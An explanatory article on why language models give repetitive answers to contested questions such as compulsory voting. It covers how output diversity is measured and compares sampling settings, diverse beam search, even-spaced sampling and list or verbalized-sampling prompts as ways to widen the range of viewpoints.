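# Getting varied viewpoints from language models: archive-based search compared with personas, sampling settings and list prompts

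## Why models repeat themselves on contested questions, and how variety is measured

Many people now ask large language models questions that have no single right answer, such as whether to tax inheritance or what a school should teach about religion. When asked the same question twenty times, a model tends to give much the same answer each time. Researchers call this mode collapse, meaning that the model gives a few typical answers far more often than others that are just as acceptable. (In statistics, the mode is the most frequent value.) Mode collapse does the most harm on contested questions, where informed people reasonably disagree, because somebody needed to hear the missing answers.

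Four main methods can produce a wider set of good answers without retraining the model. A user can change how the model picks its words, ask it for many distinct answers, or instruct it to speak as different people. The fourth and most elaborate method is archive-based search, or quality-diversity search, in which a program keeps the best answer found for each kind of viewpoint and builds new answers from those.

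Take the question "Should voting be compulsory?" and suppose that a model always gives one of four stances, each with its usual reason.

| Stance and main reason | Assumed probability | Chance of appearing in ten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Voting should stay voluntary, because a right to vote includes a right to abstain | 0.90 | almost 100% |
| Voting should be compulsory, because full turnout makes politicians court the poor and the young | 0.07 | 52% |
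| Attendance should be compulsory but a blank ballot allowed, so that discontent shows up in the count | 0.02 | 18% |
| Voting should be compulsory only at a citizen's first election, to form the habit | 0.01 | 10% |

These probabilities are made up for illustration. The right-hand column shows the chance that a stance with probability p appears at least once in ten independent runs of the question, which is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. Adding up the column gives the average number of distinct stances in ten answers, 1.00 + 0.52 + 0.18 + 0.10, or about 1.8. About a third of the time, all ten answers take the first stance. More runs add stances slowly. A hundred answers contain 3.5 stances on average, and a user would need about 300 for a 95% chance of seeing the rarest one.

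The effective number of stances measures the same problem with a single figure that does not depend on how often the user asks. It is the exponential of the entropy, exp(−Σ p ln p), and equals the number of equally common stances that would be as hard to predict as the model's answers. It is 1 for a model that always takes the same stance and 4 for one that takes four stances equally often. For the voting question, the entropy is 0.405 and the effective number is about 1.5.

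### Why the answers narrow

A model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn. The 0.90 in the table is the sum of the probabilities of a vast number of texts in favor of voluntary voting, so a model can take the same stance almost every time even though it almost never repeats a paragraph. Repetition is easier to see in short answers. In *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 repeatedly answered Valparaíso, Chile, when asked to name a random city in the world.

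The lopsided probabilities come largely from the later stages of training. Developers first train a base model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This model can imitate many kinds of writer, including rambling and unhelpful ones. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In preference training, people or other models compare answers, and developers then train the model to produce the preferred kind more often.

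Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the narrowing to raters' preference for typical text. Psychologists have long found that people like text that is familiar and easy to process. Zhang and colleagues tested for this preference in HelpSteer, a dataset of rated answers, using 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that raters had marked as equally correct. They measured how typical each answer was by its probability under a base model. Raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful, with an estimated weight on typicality of 0.57 using one base model and 0.65 using another, both far from zero. Differences in correctness cannot explain this preference, but some of it may reflect real merit, since clear answers are often predictable.

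What such a weight does to a model follows from a short derivation. Leaving out noise, write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as its true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the base model:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Standard preference training maximises this reward minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the base model. The best possible solution is

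π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally useful, the exponential is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. Any α above zero makes γ larger than 1, and raising probabilities to such a power and rescaling them makes the large ones larger and the small ones smaller. The stances on a contested question are tied in this way. For example, a base model might give the four stances on voting probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.11, an effective number of 3.3. If each stance is treated as a single text, cubing these probabilities (γ = 3) and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01.

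Two stances rarely tie exactly in raters' scores, and even a small gap reduces variety. With β at 0.1, a 0.3-point lead multiplies a stance's odds against its rival by e³, or about 20. To counter this, Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which asks the model for several answers and a probability for each.

Preference training is only part of the cause, and in some models a small part. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tracked variety on 15 tasks through the post-training of Olmo 3, a model family whose developers publish the intermediate versions. One line of the family learned step-by-step reasoning from the outputs of two other models. In that line, supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in meaning, and preference training removed another 4 points. In a line trained on sample answers from a wider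 range of sources, supervised fine-tuning removed 38% and preference training another 23 points. Versions that skipped both stages and went straight to reinforcement learning, which is trial and error against a reward, kept 93% of the base model's variety.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, also attribute the loss of variety to the sample answers, and they found that larger models lose more. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models write more varied stories than smaller ones, but larger fine-tuned models mostly write less varied ones. They attribute this to large models fitting a narrow set of sample answers more closely. Training on more samples of the same narrow kind reduced variety further.

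### How alike the answers are

The best-known measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations with a chatbot and had 25 models answer each 50 times, with ordinary settings for random sampling. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate program computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts have nothing in common. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Random pairs of answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

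Changing models helped less than one might expect, because the average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Asked for a short description of a range of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies on different continents, both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". For each request, Jiang and colleagues also took the 50 most similar answers from the pool of 1,250 and counted the models that had written them. The average was about eight, whereas it would be one if the models wrote in entirely separate ways.

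These figures overstate the collapse. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object that answers to different requests are a weak baseline, since any two answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and a format. Using answers supplied by Jiang and colleagues, they compared pairs that respond to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs already have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. The count of eight models is also less striking given that only about 22 would appear among the 50 even if answers carried no trace of the model that wrote them. Some effect remains, since the same-request pairs in the original study exceed 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas. But nobody has collected people's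 answers to the same requests, so it is unknown how much of the repetition is specific to models.

Jiang and colleagues had illustrated the hivemind with metaphors about time, which fell into two groups on their plot, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues rechecked the content directly by having a language model label what each of 750 new answers compared time to. The answers came from 15 models, most of them newer, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, and the rest used rarer images such as pickpockets, glaciers and candles. Many of the rarer images came from answers that offered several metaphors. Among answers that committed to one, the river's share was 85.1% and the effective number of images was 1.86. This is close to the voting example, with one dominant answer and a few alternatives that the models can produce but seldom do.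 Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, so other topics should show somewhat more variety. But the newer models still gave similar answers. Averaged over all 12 topics, the similarity among one model's answers was 0.805.

Findings about metaphors may not apply to political views, and there is less evidence on contested questions. Karouzos and colleagues used the PRISM dataset to test whether training imposes a single perspective on contested topics. On PRISM, the reasoning line of Olmo 3 lost 78% of its variety in meaning, one of the largest losses in the study. Yet a classifier still detected more contradiction than agreement among that line's answers. Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether these contradictions were real differences of stance or incoherence.

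### What counts as different

Counting different words is the simplest way to measure variety, but it is the wrong way to measure variety of viewpoints. On story prompts, Karouzos and colleagues found that the reasoning line's variety of wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while its variety in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The same can happen with opinions. "Nobody should be fined for staying at home on polling day" and "Abstention is itself a democratic choice" both defend voluntary voting but share almost no words. Changing a single word can also reverse a position, as in "Voting should be compulsory" and "Voting should be voluntary".

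Which differences matter depends on the task. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight kinds of task, each with its own standard for when two answers differ. For advice and opinions, they differ if they express different views or perspectives. In the study, 11 people judged whether 105 pairs of answers were meaningfully different, and automatic measures were compared with the majority verdict. The correlation was 0.63 for a measure of vocabulary, 0.78 for embedding distance, and 0.90 to 0.94 for language models that scored the answers using a prompt that spelled out the task's standard. The study is small, with only 15 pairs per kind of task, but the three methods rank in the order the voting sentences would suggest.

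Five measures recur in tests of methods for widening a set of answers. Mean pairwise embedding distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two answers, averaged over all pairs. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, uses it as the main measure of opinion diversity because it does not change systematically with the number of answers. But Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that it rises more slowly as variety grows. In a large set made up of equally common and completely dissimilar kinds of answer, the average distance is 0.5 with two kinds, 0.75 with four and 0.875 with eight.

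A cluster count avoids the flattening. A program groups answers whose similarity passes a chosen threshold, then counts the groups. The count depends on the threshold and tends to rise with the number of answers.

The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng introduced, needs no threshold. For n answers, build an n-by-n table K of their similarities, with ones down the diagonal, and divide it by n. The eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result are never negative and add up to 1, so they behave like probabilities, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

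Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The Vendi score equals 1 when all n answers are identical and n when no two have anything in common, so it measures the effective number of dissimilar answers. A set of 90 blue diamonds and 10 yellow squares scores 1.4 rather than 2 because most of the items are blue diamonds. If answers on voting have similarity 1 within a stance and 0 between stances, the Vendi score of a large sample is the effective number of stances, 1.5.

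Coverage is the share of the possible kinds of answer that appear at least once. Ten answers to the voting question cover, on average, 1.8 of the 4 possible kinds, or 45%. Unlike embedding measures, coverage requires somebody to list the possible kinds beforehand.

The QD score measures both the variety and the quality of answers. Archive search sorts answers into cells, one for each kind of answer. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* (2023), an early application of this method to text, defines the score as the sum of the highest quality found in each cell. Two excellent answers in separate cells, at 0.95 each, give 1.9, while four mediocre answers in separate cells, at 0.5 each, give 2.0. A higher QD score can therefore mean more kinds of answer, better answers, or a gain in one that outweighs a loss in the other, so it helps to read it alongside coverage.

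Irrelevant answers can distort several of these measures, as an example with three sets of four answers to the voting question shows. In the example, two rewordings of one stance are assumed to have a similarity of 0.9, and two different stances 0.7, roughly the level that Schaeffer and colleagues measured for different ideas. An irrelevant answer, a recipe for lentil soup, has a similarity of 0.1 to everything else.

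| Set of four answers | Stances covered | Mean pairwise distance | Clusters (threshold 0.75) | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rewordings of "keep it voluntary" | 1 of 4 | 0.10 | 1 | 1.4 |
| One answer for each stance | 4 of 4 | 0.30 | 4 | 2.2 |
| Three rewordings and a soup recipe | 1 of 4 | 0.50 | 2 | 2.2 |

The set with the recipe has by far the largest mean distance, and on the Vendi score it ties with the set that covers every stance. The cluster count ranks the sets correctly, but only at this threshold. At 0.65, the value Yao uses for single opinions, the four stances would merge into one cluster and the soup recipe would stay in a separate one.

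On a set of short programming tasks, Karouzos and colleagues found that only 38% of the apparent loss of variety remained when they looked at correct programs alone. The rest came from the disappearance of incorrect programs, which is not a harmful loss.

Friedman and Dieng therefore advise pairing the Vendi score with a measure of quality. Banayeeanzade and colleagues build validity into the measure itself. They compute the effective number over valid answers only and divide it by the number of valid answers that exist, which gives about 0.37 for the voting question. Yao uses a language model to extract each separate opinion from an answer, leaving out facts, hedges and pleasantries, and embeds only the opinions. For the cluster count and the Vendi score, Yao also randomly samples every set down to the size of the smallest in the comparison and averages over 30 samples, so that a method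 cannot score higher just by producing more text.

### Covering the range and matching a population

Someone preparing for a debate wants every serious position once, however few people hold it, while a researcher who uses a model as a stand-in for voters wants each position as often as voters hold it. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls the first aim Overton pluralism, which means giving the whole spectrum of reasonable answers (the Overton window is the range of positions a public treats as acceptable). It calls the second distributional pluralism, which means matching the distribution of answers in a given population.

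Suppose voters divide 50, 30, 15 and 5 per cent over the four stances. A list with one answer per stance has full coverage but misrepresents how common each stance is, because it gives the rarest a quarter of the answers. Twenty answers split 10, 6, 3 and 1 would match the voters exactly. Measuring that match requires comparing the answers with the distribution of views in the population, which neither coverage nor the Vendi score does.

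In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compute the probability that two independent answers to the same question agree, and divide the model's figure by the population's. For the voting question, two answers from the model agree with probability 0.82 and two voters with probability 0.37, a ratio of 2.2. A ratio above 1 means that the model's answers are more uniform than the population's, and a ratio below 1 means that they are more varied. They tested four small open models on questions from the General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey, and three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models already wrote more varied programs than people did, and adding variety would make them match people less closely.

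A ratio of 1 does not prove that the model's answers match the voters'. If a model gave the first stance 30% of the time and the second 50%, its answers would agree with each other exactly as often as the voters' do, but it would reverse which stance is more common.

Measuring coverage also requires deciding whether to count positions across answers or within one. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 controversial yes-or-no questions to Llama 2, five times each, before and after post-training. The base model mostly answered yes or no, in an average of 37 words. The chat version averaged 412 words and mostly presented both sides, far more consistently from one sample to the next. After post-training, the answers varied less across samples, but each covered a wider range of positions, which may be better for a user who reads one long answer.

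But "both sides" is a coarse label. An essay on the merits and drawbacks of compulsory voting would fit it and could still leave out the blank ballot and the first-election rule. A small model from 2023 is also weak evidence about current ones. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* warns that a model that aims to cover the range of reasonable answers may create false balance, giving weak positions more credibility than they deserve, if nobody defines that range properly.

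In practice, coverage comes first of the two aims. Yao calls it necessary but not sufficient for simulating a population faithfully. A pollster who has all four stances and knows their real shares can weight them afterwards, but can't weight a stance that never appeared.

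## Sampling the words differently: temperature, truncation and diverse beam search

Ordinary software draws each token from the model's probabilities, and changing how it does so is the cheapest way to vary answers, since the prompt stays the same. The best-known setting is the temperature, T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

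q_i = p_i^(1/T) / Σ_j p_j^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. Lower values favor the likely tokens even more, until near zero the top token almost always wins. Higher values narrow the gaps. If temperature acted directly on the four stances on compulsory voting, it would work well:

| Stance | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting should stay voluntary | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
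| Compulsory, for fuller turnout | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Compulsory attendance, blank ballot allowed | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Compulsory at the first election only | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Average number of stances in ten answers | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

A temperature of 3 would undo the narrowing in the earlier example, where preference training in effect cubed the base model's probabilities. Taking cube roots gives back the original 0.52, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.11.

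In practice temperature acts on tokens, and many tokens can express the same stance. Suppose the next word settles the stance, and the model has ten equally likely words for the dominant stance, at 0.09 each, but only one for each rival. At T = 1.5 the ten words together keep 0.87 of the probability, compared with 0.76 in the table. Ten answers then show 2.0 stances on average instead of 2.6, because much of the added randomness goes into choosing among synonyms. Measured gains are also small. Yao found that raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 had a negligible effect on the diversity of opinions. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity* counted 22 to 23 categories of idea at temperatures of 1.0 and 1.5, compared with 28 from people.

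### Cutting off unlikely words

High temperatures also produce nonsense. A vocabulary may hold 100,000 tokens, nearly all of them unsuitable at any given point. Suppose that four suitable tokens, in the same proportions as the four stances, share 99.9% of the probability, and that 100,000 unsuitable ones split the remaining 0.1% equally. The unsuitable tokens' combined share rises to 28% at T = 1.5 and 87% at T = 2. Each one is still unlikely, but there are so many that the text soon becomes incoherent.

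Truncation removes unlikely tokens before sampling. The simplest rule, top-k, keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p, or nucleus sampling, adds tokens in order from the most likely until their total probability reaches p. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's, so it keeps fewer tokens when one is much more likely than the rest.

In the example at T = 1.5, a top-p of 0.95 keeps all four suitable tokens, but also about 82,000 unsuitable ones. A min-p of 0.1 removes every unsuitable token, but also the two least likely suitable ones, because they have only 8% and 5% of the top token's probability. A min-p of 0.01 keeps all four suitable tokens and removes every unsuitable one. At best, truncation makes a higher temperature safe to use, and it never adds a stance that the model couldn't already express.

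### What temperature did to advice and opinions

Jain and colleagues compared temperature with prompting on 344 requests, 88 of which asked for advice or opinions. For each request and method, they collected five replies from each of five models, and three judge models counted how many of the five were meaningfully different. A score of 1 means all five replies gave essentially the same answer. The last column gives the score for a plain list prompt, which asks for five different responses at once.

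| Model | Low temperature | Medium | High | List prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.24 | 3.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 1.25 | 3.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.07 | 1.40 | 1.61 | 3.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.11 | 1.49 | 1.75 | 3.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.20 | 1.28 | 1.52 | 3.92 |

"High" temperature means 2.0 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 1.0 for the others. Even at 2.0, GPT-4o gave barely more than one distinct reply out of five, though its wording changed a good deal. Of all the different words in a pair of replies, the share that appeared in only one reply rose from 48% at the lowest temperature to 74% at the highest.

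On questions with a single correct answer, where variety is unwanted because at most one answer can be right, a higher temperature raised GPT-4o's number of distinct answers from 1.57 to 2.38. That increase is about five times the increase on advice and opinions. Most of the factual questions came from a set written to be hard for leading models, so many of the answers were probably guesses.

The test may understate what temperature can do. Jain and colleagues kept top-p at 0.9 throughout, which discards roughly the least likely tenth of the probability. In the voting example, that tenth holds all three minority stances. The requests also included what to name a baby and what to buy for a birthday, so the scores aren't specific to contested questions. But the gap between 1.24 and 3.65 is too wide for either point to reverse the ranking.

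Prompts that asked for one new reply at a time, with the earlier ones in view, scored 2.84 with GPT-4o and 2.98 with Claude Sonnet 4. Jain and colleagues also tried prompts that specified what should differ between replies for each kind of task. With Claude Sonnet 4, this raised the score for one-at-a-time prompting from 2.98 to 4.11 and the score for list prompting from 3.50 to 4.32. The model first had to identify the kind of task, which the three commercial models did correctly 82% to 86% of the time, Llama 56% and Mistral 46%. The added variety lowered the quality of GPT-4o's replies only slightly when judge models graded them against a checklist written for each request, but their scores from a general-purpose reward model dropped sharply.

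### Why no cutoff works well

The min-p of 0.01 worked in the example because every suitable token ranked above every unsuitable one. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested whether real models rank tokens this way. For each candidate token, they made a model continue a text with that token and then complete it by always taking the most likely next token. A judge model scored each result for grammar and sense. In one test, Qwen3.5-35B continued a story that began with "In". The token ranked 43rd turned the opening word into "Inedible", and the story scored 8 out of 10, just below the pass mark. The token ranked 42,273rd, "cartoons", led to a story that scored 10.

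Any cutoff low enough to keep good openings such as "cartoons" also keeps many bad tokens. Banayeeanzade and colleagues call this a failure of order calibration. They measured it in models of nine sizes from the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. Larger models ranked tokens slightly better, but at every size only a small share of good continuations survived when 80% of the tokens kept had to be good.

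The losses also multiply along the text. If a cutoff removes a tenth of the good continuations at each of 20 positions, only 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of the good texts can still be generated. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a general version of this for texts with many positions where a cutoff must either keep bad tokens or remove good ones. Any cutoff rule that keeps the output mostly valid leaves a share of valid texts that shrinks exponentially with the number of such positions.

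Perfect ranking would still leave a failure of shape calibration, meaning that the probabilities are too uneven among the good tokens. To isolate it, Banayeeanzade and colleagues assume that every good token outranks every bad one and that probability falls by a constant factor from each rank to the next. Let m be the number of positions with more than one good token, and let Div be the effective number of valid answers divided by the number that exist. If at least a share 1 − ε of the output is valid, then at any temperature

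Div ≤ exp(−m · c(ε))

where c(ε) grows towards ln 2 as the demand for validity gets stricter. For 95% validity, c works out at about 0.22. With 20 such positions, Div can't exceed about 1.3%. A temperature high enough to even out the good tokens also lifts the bad ones behind them. Real distributions don't follow this pattern exactly, so the figure is a guide to how fast variety disappears and should not be taken as a measurement. Exact calculations with Olmo 3 7B agree with it in direction. When the model had to produce random digits, the trade-off between validity and variety grew steeper as the sequence went from two digits to four.

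Banayeeanzade and colleagues tried many combinations of temperature and cutoff on open-ended requests such as stories, jokes and poems. For each cutoff rule, they report the most varied result that was still at least 80% valid. The mean embedding distance was 0.25 with no cutoff, 0.25 with top-p, 0.29 with min-p and 0.33 with top-k. An "oracle" that restricted only the first two tokens of each text, drawing them from tokens already marked as good, reached 0.40. Scores varied a lot between requests, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15, but the oracle's higher score suggests that models contain usable alternatives that the standard rules miss.

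This evidence is of limited use for judging variety in viewpoints. The judge model was used only to check whether a text was grammatical, sensible and relevant, and it agreed with human raters on about 81% of texts. Ten fluent defenses of voluntary voting would all pass that check, so even a perfect cutoff could recover many good sentences without adding a new stance.

### Diverse beam search

Beam search replaces the random draw with a search for probable texts. A program holds a fixed number of unfinished texts, or beams, extends each one with every possible next token, and keeps the most probable results. The finished texts often differ by only a word or two. In 2016 Vijayakumar and colleagues proposed diverse beam search to spread them out. It works as follows:

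1. The program divides the beams into groups, for example six beams into three groups of two.
2. At each position in the text, the first group runs an ordinary beam search.
3. The second group then chooses its tokens for the same position, with a penalty on any token that the first group has just used there.
4. Each later group pays a penalty for the tokens of all the groups before it. When every group has chosen, the program moves on to the next position.

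In the usual version, a candidate token adds this much to the score of its text:

log p(token | text so far) − λ · n

Here n is the number of times earlier groups used that token at that position, and λ is the weight of the penalty. At λ = 0, every group produces the same texts. A very large λ makes later groups choose tokens that fit the text poorly.

Different words can express the same viewpoint. Suppose there are three groups of one beam each, with λ = 1.5. After "Voting should", the model gives "stay" a probability of 0.60, "remain" 0.25 and "be" 0.15. For the next word, it gives "voluntary" 0.80, "optional" 0.12 and "compulsory" 0.08. The first group writes "Voting should stay voluntary". For the second group, the penalty lowers the score of "stay" from −0.5 to −2.0, so "remain" wins with −1.4 and the group writes "Voting should remain voluntary". The third group chooses "be" because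 "stay" and "remain" are both penalized. Two groups have already used "voluntary", so its score drops to −3.2, and "optional" (−2.1) beats "compulsory" (−2.5). The third group therefore writes "Voting should be optional", which takes the same stance as the other two sentences.

Doubling λ to 3 makes the third group produce "Voting should be compulsory", but only because the example has just two words for the dominant stance. A real model has many such words, and a heavy penalty also falls on words that every answer needs, such as "the". Because the penalty compares tokens position by position, an extra word near the start can shift the rest of a sentence out of alignment, so it can repeat an earlier sentence with almost no penalty.

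### Spacing the draws evenly

Temperature, truncation and diverse beam search all change how likely each answer is, usually reducing quality somewhat. *Improving the Diversity of LLM Outputs without a Trade-off* (Sato, 2026) builds on arithmetic sampling, an existing technique that avoids this. The next-token probabilities can be drawn as arcs around a circle, with longer arcs for likelier tokens. Independent sampling picks each point on the circle at random, so several points may land on the same arc. Arithmetic sampling picks one point at random and spaces the others evenly from it. Each point on its own is still equally likely to land anywhere, so each answer keeps its original probability, but repeats within the set become rarer.

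If each of the four stances on voting occupied one unbroken arc, ten evenly spaced draws would hit the arcs of 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. They would find 2.0 stances on average, compared with 1.8 for independent draws. The advantage grows with the number of draws. A hundred evenly spaced draws would be certain to include the rarest stance, whereas independent sampling needs about 300 for a 95% chance. Sato proves that any particular text is certain to appear if the number of draws is at least 1 divided by the text's probability. But a stance is spread over a vast number of texts whose arcs are scattered around the circle, so real gains should be smaller.

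Even spacing can still produce "Christmas" and "christmas" as two separate answers. Sato adds a step that reorders the vocabulary so that tokens with similar meanings sit next to each other and act almost like one long arc. When asked which day most people call home, a small Qwen model with the standard order began its three answers with "Christmas", "christmas" and "Halloween". With the new order, they began with "christmas", "Thanksgiving" and "Mother".

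The reordering takes under four minutes per model, and the method then adds about two millionths of a second per token. The benefit of reordering is also small. Sato tested four open models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on ProtoQA, a set of everyday questions with several common answers, and drew three answers to each. Evenly spaced draws covered about 2 to 4 percentage points more of people's answers than independent draws, but the new order accounted for at most 0.33 points of that gain. ProtoQA answers are a few words long, and Sato did not test opinions. Reordering might make sampled opinions less varied, because opposites such as "voluntary" and "compulsory" occur in similar contexts and may end up side by side.

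### Which models still offer these settings

Users of several leading commercial models can no longer use these methods. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, developers should leave temperature, top-p and top-k out of their requests to both models, and some values return an error. Similar restrictions apply to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5, and go back at least to Claude Opus 4.7. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, lists the removal of all three settings among the main changes in Opus 4.7.

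OpenAI's restrictions depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 accept temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities only with reasoning switched off. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2* says reasoning was off by default in that model. OpenAI states that reasoning can't be switched off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. According to LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many providers, OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that set a temperature. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can still run without reasoning, and they should accept a temperature in that mode if the older rule carries over.

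A user who can see token probabilities can find rare alternatives without sampling repeatedly until one appears. According to a user in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, requesting them on GPT-5 models returns the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". Diverse beam search and Sato's method need control over the choice of every token as well as the probabilities, which in practice means running an open-weight model on one's own hardware.

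### When sampling settings are enough

Temperature works best when answers are short, because short answers leave little room for rephrasing. Jain and colleagues asked GPT-4o for random picks, such as a number between 1 and 100, and got 1.86 distinct replies out of five at the lowest temperature and 3.14 at T = 1. Raising the temperature to 2.0 did not increase the number further. Models can also rank tokens much better on such tasks. When Banayeeanzade and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B for a random US state, all the valid tokens ranked above the invalid ones. A cutoff that kept exactly the right number of tokens at each step restored full variety without any invalid answers, but none of the standard rules set the cutoff there on its own.

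Sampling also produces more variety when the model's probabilities are broad to begin with. On practical design problems, Llama 3.1 8B went from 2.58 distinct solutions out of five at the lowest temperature to 4.20 at T = 1, close to the 4.56 it reached with a list prompt. GPT-4o rose only from 1.22 to 1.32, even at T = 2, compared with 3.80 with a list prompt. The same holds for stances, where the base model's probabilities are 0.52, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.11. Ten ordinary draws already contain 3.4 of the four stances on average, and a temperature of 1.5 would raise that to at most 3.6.

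## Asking the model for many distinct answers

Temperature and cutoffs can only rescale the probabilities a prompt produces, which already favor one stance. Changing the prompt changes the probabilities themselves. A user can ask for ten different answers in one reply (list prompting) or ask for one new answer at a time while showing the model its earlier ones (iterative prompting). Verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, asks the model to list several answers and give a probability for each. All three methods work in an ordinary chat window, even with models that no longer accept a temperature setting.

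For the question about compulsory voting, the prompts might read like this:

| Method | Example prompt |
|---|---|
| List prompting | Should voting be compulsory? Give ten answers that differ in their position or in the main reason for it. Write three sentences on each. |
| Iterative prompting | Should voting be compulsory? Here are the answers so far: (earlier answers, pasted in full). Give one new answer whose position or main reason differs from all of them. |
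| Verbalized sampling | Should voting be compulsory? Give five possible answers, each with a numeric probability. Sample them at random from the full distribution of answers. |

The verbalized sampling prompt has a variant for unusual answers, which tells the model to give only answers with a probability below 0.10.

### Why one reply can hold more variety than several

In independent sampling, the model generates each answer without access to the others. If the first answer defends voluntary voting, the second is still 90% likely to do the same. When the model writes a list, all the answers are in one text, so each new item depends on the earlier items and on the request that they differ. This makes a second defense of voluntary voting less likely after the first.

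Suppose the model never repeats a stance within a list and otherwise keeps its usual proportions. After an item in favor of voluntary voting, the probabilities of the other three stances rise from 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01 to 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, and a list of four items covers all four stances. Even if the model follows this rule only half the time, ten items cover about 3.9 stances on average, compared with 1.8 for ten independent answers.

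*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) tested how well a model can coordinate its answers within one reply. When told to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, GPT-4o chose A in all 200 separate calls. Over five such tasks, separate calls missed the target by 0.52 on average, while lists of many draws written in a single reply missed it by 0.03. These figures are total variation distances, the share of answers that would have to change to match the target exactly. The results show that a model can balance a set of answers when it writes them together but not when it writes them in separate calls. They don't show that a model knows which stances exist on a real question, because the prompt stated the right proportions.

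In the same study, Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and it gave 42 in 78% of calls. When they ruled out 42, it gave 37 in 52% of calls. A user who wants new viewpoints can prompt iteratively in the same way, ruling out each answer to get the model's next most common one.

In tests so far, iterative prompting has done no better than asking for a list, and often worse. Zhang and colleagues used 40 questions with at least 20 correct short answers each, such as "Name a US state", and collected 100 answers per method. Independent single answers covered 10% of the correct answers, iterative prompting 51%, and plain lists of 20 covered 64%. The gap depended heavily on the model. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 20% with iterative prompting and 60% with lists, while DeepSeek-R1 reached 68% with both. Jain and colleagues found that the methods ranked the same way on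 advice and opinions. The wording of the prompts may partly explain the weaker results for iterative prompting, since Zhang and colleagues' example of a follow-up prompt asks only for "another" joke and doesn't say that it must differ from the earlier ones.

### The case for verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues consider the extreme case of the narrowing caused by preference training, in which a model always gives its most likely reply to a prompt. Such a model can still produce variety if the user picks a prompt whose most likely reply contains several different answers.

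This model always produces a defense of voluntary voting when it is asked the plain question about voting. When it is asked for a list, it produces the same list every time, but the list may contain all four stances, and a program that picks one item at random will then return each stance a quarter of the time. When it is asked for answers with probabilities, it might give the four stances probabilities of 0.52, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.11. A program that picks items in those proportions would then recover the variety of the base model.

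The argument proves that a list of answers with probabilities can reproduce the base model's distribution, but not that the model will write accurate probabilities. It also implies that the probabilities matter mainly to someone who wants each answer to appear with a particular frequency. A plain list is enough for someone who wants every position once.

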